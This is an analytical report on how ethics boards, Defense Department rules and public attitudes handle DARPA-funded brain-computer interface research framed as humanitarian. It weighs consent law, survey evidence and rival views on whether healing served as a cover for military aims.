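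### Would a board have noticed the switch to aircraft?

Researchers need a board's approval before they change a study, and Jan Scheuermann's move from a robot arm to a flight simulator was presumably such a change. If a change is minor, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve it without a meeting. A reviewer thinking about her safety could easily have considered this one minor, since she needed no new surgery and a simulated crash couldn't hurt anyone. But it was probably the most important change in the project for how the technology might eventually be used. It is unknown how the board in Pittsburgh handled it.

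The answer might be in the board's minutes, which must record votes, the reasons for requiring changes and a summary of any disputed issues. Such minutes are also the most likely place to find evidence for claim C, that humanitarian framing caused weaker scrutiny. But boards only have to keep records for three years, or for three years after the research ends if the study went ahead, so minutes from 2014 may no longer exist. The Common Rule also gives federal officials, but not the public, a right to inspect them.

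### The Defense Department's second review

Defense-funded studies go through a second review under DoD Instruction 3216.02. After a university board approves a study, a federal employee checks whether it also meets the Defense Department's requirements for research on people. If a university breaks those requirements, the department can withhold payment or end the award. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* explains the rules to researchers and reflects changes that took effect in July 2025.

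The rules protect soldiers in some detail. Commanders may not influence subordinates to volunteer, and they may not attend the sessions where researchers recruit them. If researchers recruit military personnel in a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsperson must be present. Researchers also can't call a risk minimal on the grounds that soldiers face similar dangers at work.

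Some studies need additional higher-level review, including most research abroad, classified research and research that collects large amounts of genetic data from military personnel. The genetic research also needs a security review. So the department looks beyond participants' safety when it considers data sensitive, but Michigan State University lists no similar requirement for brain recordings or for a new military use.

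Under current rules, universities must also tell the department within 30 days about significant changes, such as greater risk, smaller benefit or the addition of military personnel as subjects. A laboratory would have to report that it had begun testing a decoder on soldiers, but it might not have to report connecting an existing patient's decoder to an aircraft instead of an arm. The rules in force during Scheuermann's flights may have differed.

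The human-subject rules may stop applying once a device is nearly ready for military use. At that stage, troops try out equipment under realistic conditions, and the department doesn't count this operational testing as research on human subjects. The testers would know what a headset was for, but they wouldn't need an ethics board's permission to try it.

The Department of the Air Force's version of the instruction, *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), has a new section on AI, but the document's purpose is still to protect research participants.

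### What participants have to agree to

Section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code also bars the department from spending its money on research with a human subject unless that person has given informed consent in advance. If the research is intended to benefit the subject, a legal representative may consent instead.

A restorative aim therefore has a direct legal effect. If a brain injury prevents a person from making decisions, researchers could enroll him in a study meant to restore his memory, but not in one that offered him no benefit. An older text of the law, U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects*, also lets the Secretary of Defense waive the consent requirement for a medical product the armed forces need, but only if the research may directly benefit the subject. The current law still has a waiver.

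These exceptions depend on how a study might benefit the participant, so calling a program humanitarian in a press release wouldn't be enough to qualify. Scheuermann could consent for herself, so her researchers didn't need an exception.

The rules are less clear about how much volunteers must be told about military aims. Under the Common Rule, researchers must explain a study's purposes and tell volunteers what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. The Defense Department also requires the consent form to name it as a funder. A volunteer therefore learns who is paying, but not necessarily what the funder hopes to do with the results. Scheuermann, for instance, understood that the military money was meant to help veterans. Some people in her position would want to know that the same research might help control a fighter jet. But researchers can't disclose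 a use that nobody has thought of yet, so what they should have told her depends on what they were planning when she enrolled.

Participants may have even less control over their data. Researchers must now tell participants whether they might remove identifying details from their data and use it in other studies without asking again. Researchers can also seek "broad consent" to store and reuse data that does identify the person. They must then warn participants that they may never learn the purposes of later studies and might have refused some of them. Engineers train AI decoders on brain recordings, so a patient who signs such a consent form to help paralyzed people may also be permitting research with a very different aim.

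The current rules make it easier to check what participants read. For each clinical trial with federal support, the researchers or the agency must post a consent form on a public website after recruitment closes. The agency can allow redactions of some information, such as commercial secrets.

### The FDA's question

Researchers generally need an Investigational Device Exemption from the FDA to test an unapproved implant in people. According to the National Academies, much of Jennifer Collinger's research on brain control of a robot arm took place under such an exemption. The FDA considers whether the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained justify the risks to participants. It has no reason to consider whether the decoder used to control the arm could also help fly an aircraft, unless that use would endanger the volunteer.

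Regulators also helped researchers prepare for trials of N3, the program to build a brain interface that works without surgery. DARPA said in 2019 that federal regulators were helping the teams understand how to get clearance for use in people and would guide them in applying for it. Such early advice can make a trial safer, but the regulators' task, as DARPA described it, didn't include deciding whether soldiers should have the headsets.

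### How a restorative aim makes approval easier

Brain surgery is risky enough that a study's purpose can decide whether it goes ahead. Moreno and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of surgical implants lead to complications from the operation and 24% to 50% lead to hardware problems. A paralyzed person might accept those risks for a chance to move an arm. For a healthy soldier, a review board would have no medical benefit to weigh against them. DARPA reasoned the same way when it ruled out implants for healthy soldiers.

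Moreno and colleagues argue that a board reviewing research on healthy soldiers has to weigh medical risks against military benefits, although the two have no common measure. They suspect that boards avoid this comparison by looking for personal benefits instead, such as resilience or better language skills. Researchers often give boards little information about benefits. In a 2019 consent form for a study of anti-fatigue drugs, an Army laboratory told volunteers only that they would contribute to knowledge about possible uses "in a military operational setting".

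Moreno and colleagues think soldiers might benefit indirectly. Sharper senses could help a soldier survive, and a more capable unit is safer for most of its members, much as widespread vaccination protects people who gain little from their own dose. The comparison works better for a finished product than for an experiment, because health officials recommend a vaccine after trials have shown that it works, while the first soldier to test an implant takes the risk before anyone knows whether it will help his unit.

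They also don't think soldiers should be barred from volunteering for surgery. In their view, soldiers can make informed choices, and the first question is whether an implant is militarily necessary. But they found a "glaring" lack of sustained discussion of military necessity.

The benefit to patients can be overstated too. Scheuermann's study gave her no lasting treatment, so the case for operating on her must have depended heavily on the value of what researchers would learn. A restorative aim strengthens that case, because a board can easily see the value of knowledge that might let paralyzed people feed themselves. Moreno and colleagues add that seriously ill volunteers often discount risks because they are too optimistic about a trial's benefits.

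A review board ought to hear about the military purpose of an enhancement study, because that purpose is the main reason for taking the risk. But it can approve a restorative study on medical grounds alone, without discussing the military at all.

That gives claim C some support, but less than critics might hope. The prospect of helping patients persuades the board, and that prospect would be just as real if DARPA never advertised it. For an enhancement study, the board would consider military use mainly as a benefit. It still shouldn't count the harm that might come from applying the results, because the clause on long-range effects covers enhancement studies as well as studies meant to help patients.

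### Ninety minutes on ethics

DARPA has asked some of the questions that university boards are told not to consider. Its officials group them under "ethical, legal, social implications", or ELSI, a term from the Human Genome Project. At the opening meeting of TNT, DARPA's program to help healthy people learn faster, the research teams spent 90 minutes on ethics. Steven Hyman, a neuroscientist and former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, ran the discussion.

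According to Gross's article in Defense One, the teams asked who would decide how the technology was used and whether a superior could force subordinates to use it. They also asked whether genetic tests might reveal who would respond best, whether schools or employers could discriminate on that basis, and what would happen if stimulation affected people's ability to tell right from wrong. Hyman had a related worry that any device that sends signals into the brain would almost certainly affect the circuits involved in social and moral emotions, with unpredictable effects on the conduct of war.

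These are good questions, and several are about end use. But Doug Weber, the program's creator, told Gross, "The main thing I remember is that we ran out of time". The Arizona State team also had an ethicist on staff to look for problems ahead. Gross doesn't report that either the session or the ethicist changed any of the experiments.

The label on a device can matter even after the research ends, as the question about superiors shows. Tennison and Moreno quote a passage saying that US soldiers must accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty, but that experimental treatments are a harder case. If military doctors decided that a nerve stimulator kept tired soldiers fit for duty, a commander might have a stronger claim to order its use than if the doctors called it an enhancement.

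For N3, DARPA announced that independent legal and ethical experts had agreed to comment on progress and consider possible military and civilian applications. This is the closest any of these programs came to an end-use review. DARPA said the experts would "provide insights", but it didn't say that they could delay an experiment or that DARPA would have to publish or respond to their advice.

DARPA took a similar position the next year. A spokesman, Jared Adams, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD Needs New Policies, Ethics For Brain-Computer Links* (2020) that the agency was "committed to exploring" the implications of future human uses of brain-computer interfaces. The article covered a study of military brain interfaces in which RAND, a research organization, suggested that the technology might warrant a dedicated oversight mechanism for the whole Defense Department as it matured. RAND probably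 made this suggestion because it did not think the existing arrangements were enough.

Gross asked Justin Sanchez, then head of DARPA's biological technologies office, whether anyone in Congress had good ideas for regulating brain interfaces. Sanchez replied that "DARPA's mission isn't to define or even direct those things". He expected the market to guide the technology, because companies would have to convince people that their products were useful. This doesn't address military headsets, whose main customer would be the Defense Department, though it may be a reasonable prediction for consumer ones.

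### Did Congress forbid a "superperson"?

Congress can consider how a technology will be used, and it can stop a program. Its objections had already caused trouble for Total Information Awareness, DARPA's surveillance program. Geoffrey Ling told Gross that lawmakers had also set a limit on human enhancement. "Congress was very specific," he said. "They don't want us to build a superperson."

Ling was repeating what colleagues had told him about a "directive". Gross's Defense One article gives no date, bill number or wording for it. The consent law can't be the source, because it doesn't mention enhancement. A general ban would also be hard to reconcile with TNT, an openly announced enhancement program.

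The story may still have some basis. A committee could have warned DARPA informally, or given it an instruction about one program that was exaggerated in the retelling. Gross takes the message to be that DARPA couldn't announce a superperson as its goal. If he is right, that might help explain why DARPA switched between 2003 and 2005 from "enhanced" to "maintaining" when it described its research on soldiers. It would also mean that Congress had encouraged the agency to change its language without necessarily changing its research. But the directive is hearsay for now, and it shouldn't count as a limit on what DARPA can fund.

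### End-use rules for biology

The US government requires a form of end-use review for some research. Under its policy on dual-use research of concern, universities must assess whether certain experiments with dangerous biological agents and toxins could be misused, and plan how to reduce the risk. A broader version was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it the day before. The policy and the order were about biological research and did not extend this kind of review to brain interfaces.

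The policy shows that universities can examine both whether an experiment is safe and how others might misuse its results. But it would be difficult to copy for neurotechnology. Officials can list the pathogens that worry them most, but a list of dangerous decoders wouldn't help much, because the same decoder can move a wheelchair or a drone.

UNESCO's member states adopted an international standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, a few months after the United States announced that it would leave the organization at the end of 2026. The standard is a UNESCO recommendation, which doesn't bind governments, so it can't require a US ethics board or DARPA to review military uses.

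## Does a humanitarian purpose change what researchers and the public accept?

Surveys of experts, AI professionals and the German public suggest that people are more willing to accept brain technology, and to work on military AI, when the purpose is to treat patients or help disaster victims. But the surveys varied the technology's actual purpose, not just its description, so they give only indirect support to claim C, that humanitarian framing weakened scrutiny.

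### Experts on treatment and enhancement

In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) tested which features of a medical technology make specialists object to it. In June and July 2024, they asked 149 people who work on enhancement or emerging technologies whether each of eight hypothetical interventions was an enhancement and whether it was ethically acceptable. Of the respondents, 61% were academics and 26% worked for the military. The interventions varied at random in six features: type of technology, physiological goal, military goal, invasiveness, health risks and reversibility.

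Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the technology. Respondents were more likely to accept interventions that treated an injury, and less likely to accept those that gave soldiers lethal skills or took them beyond human limits. In general, features that made an intervention look like an enhancement also made it less acceptable. Respondents considered nearly 85% of the scenarios with an implanted brain-computer interface to be enhancements, compared with 41% of those with a fitness program.

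The respondents applied the word "enhancement" themselves after reading each scenario, so this result doesn't show that the word puts experts off. Their ethical judgments also seem to have depended on more than that category, because whether a procedure was reversible substantially affected whether they found it ethical but hardly affected whether they called it an enhancement.

The size of the effects is harder to judge. Evans and colleagues write that major surgery lowered acceptability by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is probably the average score for scenarios with major surgery, since their method estimates averages, not reductions. If so, respondents leaned slightly toward accepting even these scenarios. The researchers place drugs and brain interfaces that push soldiers past normal limits near the midpoint of the scale and call them "morally precarious rather than firmly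 unacceptable". With opinion this close to the midpoint, a good purpose could easily change the decision.

### Officers on keeping an implant

Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, surveyed mid-ranking officers at the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College. They invited 1,353 people and analyzed 332 responses. They asked whether the military's decision about removing a neural implant should depend on whether the implant treats a condition or enhances a function. About 47% agreed, 15% disagreed, and the rest were less certain. The answers for brain-controlled prostheses were almost the same.

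The officers agreed much more about consent. Some 89% thought military personnel should be free to decide whether to take part in research on implants, and 96% thought they should know before surgery whether they could keep the device after leaving the military.

In workshops before the survey, officers discussed a soldier who loses a limb in battle and receives a stronger artificial one. They thought it would be unfair to replace it with an ordinary prosthesis when he left the military, because a limb connected to the brain becomes part of the person. They worried about such strength in civilian life, but the injury seems to have made them more tolerant of an enhancement that came with the treatment.

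The survey is weak evidence for claim C, though. Sattler and colleagues didn't ask whether a medical purpose would make officers more likely to approve a program or less likely to question it. The officers were also volunteers, mostly from European forces, and may not represent the people who approve research.

### AI professionals on defense contracts

A humanitarian purpose seems to help with recruitment. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of AI professionals at US companies, conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of about 4,000 people emailed, 160 responded. Overall, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

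The survey included an experiment. Each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Defense Department contract that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. The researchers give these figures for three of the contracts:

| Contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather for global disaster relief, with US allies | 26 | 81% |
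| Augmented reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in US combat efforts | 19 | 42% |

These groups are so small that, by a standard calculation, the true gap between the two US contracts could be anywhere from about 17 to 70 percentage points. The people who answered may also differ from the 96% who didn't.

Even a larger sample wouldn't have isolated the effect of framing, because the product changed along with the purpose. Someone might refuse to work on a combat headset because of what it does, however the Pentagon described it. Respondents also preferred the weather contracts to a fifth contract, for back-office software. This suggests that they wanted to do good as well as avoid harm, although they may have preferred predicting storms because it is more interesting than office administration. Respondents chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit of defense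 work.

General assurances had less effect. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Of the 72 people who answered a question about them, more than half said the principles didn't change their willingness to work on the department's projects, and almost all the others said the principles made them more willing.

Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who was paying for their projects, so many may never have had to weigh a funder's motives.

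Another survey found that machine-learning researchers also distinguish between military uses. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 524 researchers surveyed in 2019, 17% of those contacted. They were asked how they felt about other researchers working on three military or intelligence applications. About 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Armies can't fight without logistics, so these researchers seem to have objected more to what a system does directly than to helping the military.

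RAND ran the largest of these surveys, of 1,178 software engineers, between December 2020 and April 2021. According to CSET, which later compared it with its own survey, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with a group of uses that RAND called protective or non-battlefield. That group included help in natural disasters, but also battlefield supply chains and the use of force against unmanned weapons, so the result reflects more than approval of humanitarian work. Only 1.1% of those invited responded. Two Pentagon offices paid for the study, according to its data protection plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

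All three surveys predate the current AI boom, and opinions may have changed since. None covered neuroscientists' views on taking military money. Evans and colleagues recruited from neuroscience, among other fields, but they didn't ask about funding either.

### What the public thinks of brain implants

Americans are wary of brain implants for healthy people. In November 2021, Pew Research Center (2022) asked 10,260 adults about chips that would improve cognitive function. Fifty-six percent thought they would be bad for society and 13% good, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. These figures are about enhancement, so they don't show that Americans would object to an implant like Scheuermann's.

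*Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (Sattler and Pietralla, 2022) compared treatment with enhancement in two experiments with a representative sample of German adults. One was about devices that stimulate the brain (1,090 people) and the other about brain-computer interfaces (1,089 people). Each person read one description of a device, presented as either a treatment or an enhancement and as either implanted or worn. The researchers also varied whether they asked first about moral acceptability or about willingness to use the device. The table shows how much each change affected ratings of moral acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 4.

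| Change | Brain stimulation | Brain-computer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement instead of treatment | −2.15 | −1.92 |
| Implanted instead of worn | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Moral question first | +0.08 (could be chance) | +0.17 |

Sattler and Pietralla asked one group about using a device for medical care and another about using it to perform better at work or in spare time. Changing the purpose moved opinion by about half the length of the scale, far more than changing whether the device needed surgery. This is the best evidence that purpose matters to the public, but the two groups were judging different uses, and the study didn't mention a military funder. The order of the questions, which changed nothing about the device, had little effect. Question order is a much subtler change than a humanitarian description, so this result doesn't show that such a description would have little effect.

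A newer pair of German experiments found a weaker version of the same preference. In the first, reported in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026), 1,142 people read about a futuristic wearable brain interface that would restore, maintain, improve or expand an ability. They judged restoration more favorably on moral grounds, though the researchers call the effect relatively small. So the size of the public's preference seems to depend heavily on how researchers describe the options.

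In the second experiment, 1,201 people watched a video of someone using a brain interface to help them drive under stress. Respondents judged the technology slightly more favorably when the driver was disabled. The experiment comes closer to a test of framing because the technology stayed the same. But a disabled driver may need the help more, so respondents could have been reacting to a real difference in benefit.

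Polls about military AI are more recent but don't mention humanitarian aims. Several appeared in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In a February poll of 1,976 US adults for the think tank ITIF (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, while 29% said companies must give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a March survey of 1,541 registered voters, also found that more voters supported company limits than opposed them.

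In ITIF's poll, some 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and only 21% favored deployment. Many Americans, then, approve of research without approving of every later use of it.

### Why preferring medicine is not a mistake

A person can reasonably accept brain surgery for a paralyzed woman but not for a healthy pilot. Evans and colleagues point out that the patient stands to benefit personally from taking the risk, while a healthy soldier mostly doesn't, a difference that also matters to review boards.

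Humanitarian framing would mislead people only if it changed how they judged something other than the medical benefit. For example, they might approve a robot arm without asking whether the same technology could control aircraft, or assume that a project for patients could have no military use. The studies of brain technology didn't test this, because none of them asked respondents to approve a treatment and then told them that engineers wanted to use it for something else.

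Wehrle and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen, suggest that restorative uses and other well-regarded ones may provide a "socially legitimate entry point" for wider adoption of the technology. Critics think DARPA's prosthetics program worked this way. But the researchers' experiments didn't track whether people who accepted a restorative device went on to accept an enhancing one.

Whether people approve of a project also doesn't show how closely they scrutinize it. A reviewer can admire a project and still ask hard questions about it, or reject one they dislike without reading the details. An experiment on claim C would therefore have to measure what questions people ask, as well as what they accept.

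### An experiment on framing alone

Researchers could isolate the effect of framing by giving reviewers two versions of the same proposal. Both would describe the same decoder, paralyzed volunteers, risks and possible uses, including control of aircraft. Only the title and opening paragraph would differ. One version would begin with restoring movement to patients, and the other with controlling machines by brain signal. Each reviewer would see only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice that the project was the same.

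The reviewers would then list their questions and decide whether to approve the study, reject it or ask for an end-use review. If reviewers who read the patient-centered version asked fewer questions about aircraft, the framing must have caused the difference, because the facts were identical. The researchers could then tell all the reviewers that the laboratory now wanted to connect the decoder to a flight simulator, and ask whether this needed a new review. This would test whether the original purpose makes people less alert to a change in use.

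The same experiment could vary the funder, naming DARPA in half the proposals and the National Institutes of Health in the other half. The result is hard to predict, because naming DARPA might make some reviewers more suspicious and reassure others. Zhang and colleagues found that AI researchers working in the United States trusted the US military much less than the American public did, with average scores of 0.73 and 1.56 out of 3. But Aiken and colleagues found that most of the AI professionals who rated DARPA viewed it favorably.

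Such an experiment would need many more people than the CSET one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 385 reviewers for each version. With 20 per version, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points. The most useful participants would be people who sit on ethics boards or choose projects for funding agencies, but they are much harder to recruit than an online panel. A positive result would show that framing can weaken scrutiny, though not that it did so in Scheuermann's case.

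## Is the humanitarian purpose a cover, a real aim or inseparable from war?

An experiment like that would measure how reviewers respond to a humanitarian purpose, but it couldn't show whether DARPA's officials were sincere about that purpose. Some writers think healing was a cover for military research, while the officials describe it as a real aim, though they also had other uses in mind. Others argue that medicine can't be separated from war, or that the military should argue openly for enhancing soldiers.

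### Healing as a cover

The journalist Annie Jacobsen makes the bluntest accusation in her 2015 history of DARPA, *The Pentagon's Brain*. She thinks the agency's main goal in prosthetics was probably "to give robots, not men, better arms and hands" (quoted by Gross in Defense One). *Engineering Humans for War* (2015), an excerpt from the book in Defense One, gives some of her background evidence. The first goal of the Brain-Machine Interface program was a wireless "brain modem" for a rat, and in 2002 DARPA's Eric Eisenstadt asked a conference to imagine warfighters who have "thoughts that act". Jacobsen adds that DARPA keeps its riskiest programs secret until they appear on the battlefield, so the public record might leave out the main purpose.

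Gross summarizes Sharon Weinberger, who wrote another history of DARPA, *The Imagineers of War*, as saying that the agency has often introduced a technology through one appealing use while hiding more troubling motives. Her charge is more moderate than Jacobsen's because the appealing use can also be real. Such a pattern makes concealment more plausible with prosthetics but does not show that it happened.

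Geoffrey Ling hadn't read Jacobsen's book, but he rejected her conclusion when Gross summarized it for him. He said his team had published all its work on Revolutionizing Prosthetics and "did it for the world," and he asked why anyone building an autonomous weapon would let adversaries read about it.

Publication helps rebut the charge of secret methods but does little to rule out hidden motives, because a paper on a decoder explains how it works, not what the funder wants it for. Publishing is also normal at DARPA. In Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons*, a 2015 report reprinted from Nature, the deputy director of the agency's biology office says that researchers are almost always free to publish and that very few projects are secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest program would publish 95% of the time and one with a hidden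 aim 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be only 54% confident that the program is honest after seeing the papers.

Publication does not prevent military use either, and it may even help, since weapons researchers can read the same journals as doctors. James Giordano, a neuroethicist who advised DARPA's mood program, told Nature that anyone can use published research for their own ends, and Ling conceded to Gross that "you can weaponize anything".

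The LUKE arm is better evidence than the papers that DARPA's humanitarian aim was real. An arm meant only for robots would not need FDA approval, and it would not matter whether an amputee could wear it for 18 hours without sore skin. DARPA also supported the arm's first production run, which would have been an odd expense if it had wanted only the engineering. And because the agency funded robotics openly, it had little need to use amputees as a pretext.

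The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who reviewed Jacobsen's book for Nature in 2015, objected that where the record has gaps, Jacobsen places facts side by side and trusts readers to connect them. Finkbeiner wrote that this is effective in fiction but "unconvincing" in nonfiction. One of her examples is a passage that goes from research on regrowing limbs to speculation about hunter-killer robots. Her criticism also seems to apply to the claim about prosthetics.

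These objections don't rule out a narrower version of the charge. The LUKE arm has no brain interface, so DARPA could have wanted it for amputees while funding brain control mainly for use with aircraft or robots.

### A real aim with other uses in view

Ling and Justin Sanchez say that patients came first and that the same technology would obviously have other uses. The U.S. Air Force's *Partners build high-tech hands for wounded warriors* recounts how Ling justified the prosthetics program's short deadlines by telling scientists that "the most worthy patients" were waiting. In a 2012 talk, a year before he joined DARPA, Sanchez said he would be happy to help get somebody out of a wheelchair by the end of his career.

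Sanchez was just as open about military uses later. At the Pentagon in May 2016, he told Lopez that the program had set out to restore control to service members who had lost limbs. In the same interview, he said DARPA was "thinking deeply" about how neural interfaces interact with complex military systems, and gave aircraft as an example. DARPA's booth was showing a video of a paralyzed woman flying a simulated plane.

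The engineers' account of that experiment fits this picture and suggests that they proposed it. In a 2016 article with Probasco, McLoughlin, who co-wrote the paper on the flights, said the team wondered whether Jan Scheuermann could adapt her skill with the arm to a very different device, so "we decided to ask Jan" to fly a simulator. At first she pictured moving her wrist, but soon she just pictured how she wanted the plane to move. This account conflicts with the one McGarry attributes to Arati Prabhakar, in which Scheuermann decided she wanted to try the F-35. McLoughlin's is probably more accurate, because he was closer to the work.

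It presents the flights as scientific curiosity, but DARPA probably had to agree to them. According to Scientific American, researchers can't spend DARPA money on interesting questions they come across, and program managers work closely with their teams. If that rule applied here, someone at the agency thought six sessions of flying were worth paying for.

The managers' sincerity offers limited reassurance because it doesn't bind anyone else. Ling told Gross that DARPA provides "a fundamental tool" so that other people can do great things with it "that we're not even thinking about". A manager who believes this can sincerely want to help amputees and still have no control over what others do with the tool. Moreno raised a similar worry with Nature, saying that many people in the military think deeply about new technologies, but the political authorities above them may not let them slow down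 or change direction.

Other uses were also acknowledged unevenly. Scheuermann volunteered in 2012, but Sanchez and McLoughlin made these statements after the flights. DARPA's 2005 call for a prosthetic arm mentioned only patients.

### Care as part of war

Alison Howell, who studies how medicine and science shape warfare, argues in The Conversation that neuroscience has been tied to war from the start. American clinical neurology grew out of the Civil War, and after the Second World War military money helped establish modern neuroscience at universities and at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. She therefore thinks the search for a hidden military motive rests on a mistaken assumption, also implied by the term "dual use", that a peaceful science existed first and soldiers then misused it.

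Howell also argues that one act can both help and harm. Treating a soldier's brain injury helps him, and it also allows the military to send him back to war. *Neuroscience and War* (2017) argues that dual-use frameworks concentrate on technologies that degrade people's abilities, and so pay too little attention to rehabilitation and enhancement.

A small share of amputees return to war. Plucknette, Krueger and colleagues (2015), in *Combat-related bridge synostosis versus traditional transtibial amputation*, studied US service members who lost a leg below the knee during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the 379 whose cases the military had decided, 76 (20%) stayed on active duty, most of them in a limited or different role, and only 29 (8%) deployed again. The share could be much higher for brain injury, which is Howell's own example and is often mild. But if DARPA's purpose in prosthetics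 had been to recover fighters, the program would have been expensive for the very few who returned.

Jennifer Terry, a professor of gender and sexuality studies at the University of California, Irvine, is more concerned with the public. In *Attachments to War* (2017), she describes a "biomedicine-war nexus" in which researchers study people wounded in war, and their medical work gives people reasons to see some good in war. Her *Introduction to Attachments to War* applies this idea to displays of bionic limbs, where audiences honor the veteran, admire the engineers and look forward to a technology that might one day improve everyone's body. War then seems "a tragic but promising condition". Terry says people can be attached to war in this way without supporting it. This makes her claim hard to test, since a poll that found little support for a war wouldn't count against it.

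A related claim, that better medicine makes the human toll of war look smaller, has firmer evidence. In *Military Medicine and the Changing Costs of War*, the political scientist Fazal writes that for centuries armies had about three wounded for every soldier killed, but that the US ratio in Iraq and Afghanistan was between 10 and 17 to one. People who judge a war by its deaths therefore miss more of its harm than they used to. According to the Belfer Center, the word "casualty" has come to mean only the dead, and news outlets tend to report the number of deaths. A University of Oxford summary of Fazal's work says these trends could make the United States more willing to use force abroad.

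Fazal's survey experiments in *Life and Limb* (2020) found that the American public is generally insensitive to the difference between fatal and nonfatal casualties. People may therefore overlook injuries more because they seldom hear how many there are than because they consider them unimportant. This would help explain how medicine lowers the apparent toll of war, but it has little to do with admiration for bionic arms.

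The historical evidence for Terry's argument is mixed. The Intercept's *Disabled Veterans and the Myth of American Warfare* (2015) draws on the historian John Kinder, who describes the rehabilitation movement for disabled veterans as a campaign to "erase the painful memory of war". But peace activists after the First World War used disabled veterans, including panhandlers and amputees, as symbols of the harm war does. They chose men whom rehabilitation had failed, as one would expect if Terry is right.

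The best objection to Howell and Terry is that if all care for soldiers serves war, it's unclear why anyone should prefer a prosthetic arm to a better weapon. Refusing to fund the arm would hurt amputees and probably wouldn't prevent a war. Fazal, who shares some of Terry's worry, says she doesn't want to roll back military medicine.

Their argument still lets people tell better programs from worse if they judge a technology by its uses rather than its origins. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects the term for similar reasons and proposes that regulators identify specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military. By that test, an implant that restores touch to a veteran who lost a hand is very different from an interface for steering armed drones, even if the same agency funded both and the same engineers built them. A reviewer can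 also ask whether a treated soldier is free to leave the service. Howell would also ask what other research the military's priorities have crowded out.

### Making the case for enhancement openly

In his 2026 article, Kamieński argues that enhancing soldiers can be a legitimate goal that needs no medical excuse. He gives two main reasons. Enhancement could protect troops, for example by preventing fatal mistakes caused by lack of sleep. And a country that understands the technology could defend itself against an enemy's enhanced soldiers or disrupt their equipment. He also warns that armies can be too suspicious of useful inventions, as when the British military considered anesthetics unmanly during the Crimean War.

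Michael Goldblatt went further, asking Jacobsen how a cochlear implant that helps a deaf person hear differs from a brain chip that could help control your thoughts. One answer is that the deaf person gains an ability most people have, usually by their own or a parent's choice, while a soldier might receive the chip because a commander wants it.

Arguing openly for the military use of neurotechnology has a practical advantage over giving a medical justification, because the people who have to approve the research can see its military purpose. Openness doesn't seem to have stopped DARPA. In its 2018 call for nonsurgical interfaces, quoted in Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019), the agency said the interfaces should let soldiers work intuitively with "artificially intelligent, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems", and the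 program still went ahead.

Kamieński would start with training, recovery from mental health conditions and jobs such as image analysis, and leave direct combat for later. He wants soldiers to be able to opt out without harming their careers, and bioethicists to have real authority within research teams. Yet he says the ethicists shouldn't become a "procedural bottleneck", and people running a program on a tight schedule will see an ethicist who objects that way. His support for official "narratives" to counter negative attitudes also fits awkwardly with the informed debate he asks for.

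Consent is the hardest problem for this position. In remarks carried by BioEdge, Moreno says that the ethical implications would be immense if soldiers couldn't refuse something as invasive as remote brain control. He quotes the writer Peter W. Singer, who cites atomic testing, Agent Orange and Gulf War syndrome as reasons for soldiers to distrust the Pentagon's assurances. Telling the public about a program doesn't give soldiers the power to refuse it. Kamieński himself warns, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, that AI-assisted interfaces may weaken their users' autonomy. If he is right, a promise that soldiers can opt out may protect them less once they are wearing the device.

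### Evidence that could separate these views

Jacobsen and Ling disagree about what officials wanted, so DARPA's internal records could show which of them is closer to the truth. Those records couldn't refute Howell and Terry, whose arguments concern the effects of military medicine, or Kamieński, whose argument concerns what is justified. A person could believe, without contradiction, that Ling was sincere, that his program made war easier to accept, and that enhancement is sometimes justified.

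| Evidence | If healing was a cover | If healing was a real aim |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the 2014 flights | Aircraft or robots are the main goal | Patients' needs set the goals |
| Detailed budgets | Little money for fit, comfort and home use | Steady money for these |
| Choices between a patient's need and a military demonstration | The demonstration usually wins | The patient usually wins |
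| Published papers, good publicity and later programs for soldiers | Expected | Expected |

Most of the public record belongs in the last row, so people with opposite views can cite the same events. DARPA's support for producing the LUKE arm belongs in the second row and supports Ling's view. The U.S. Air Force article reports that DARPA had committed nearly $150 million by the program's fifth year, but that total doesn't show how much went to making arms wearable and how much to brain control. The flights might belong in the third row, but Scheuermann loved them, so it isn't clear that anyone had to choose between her interests and the military's.

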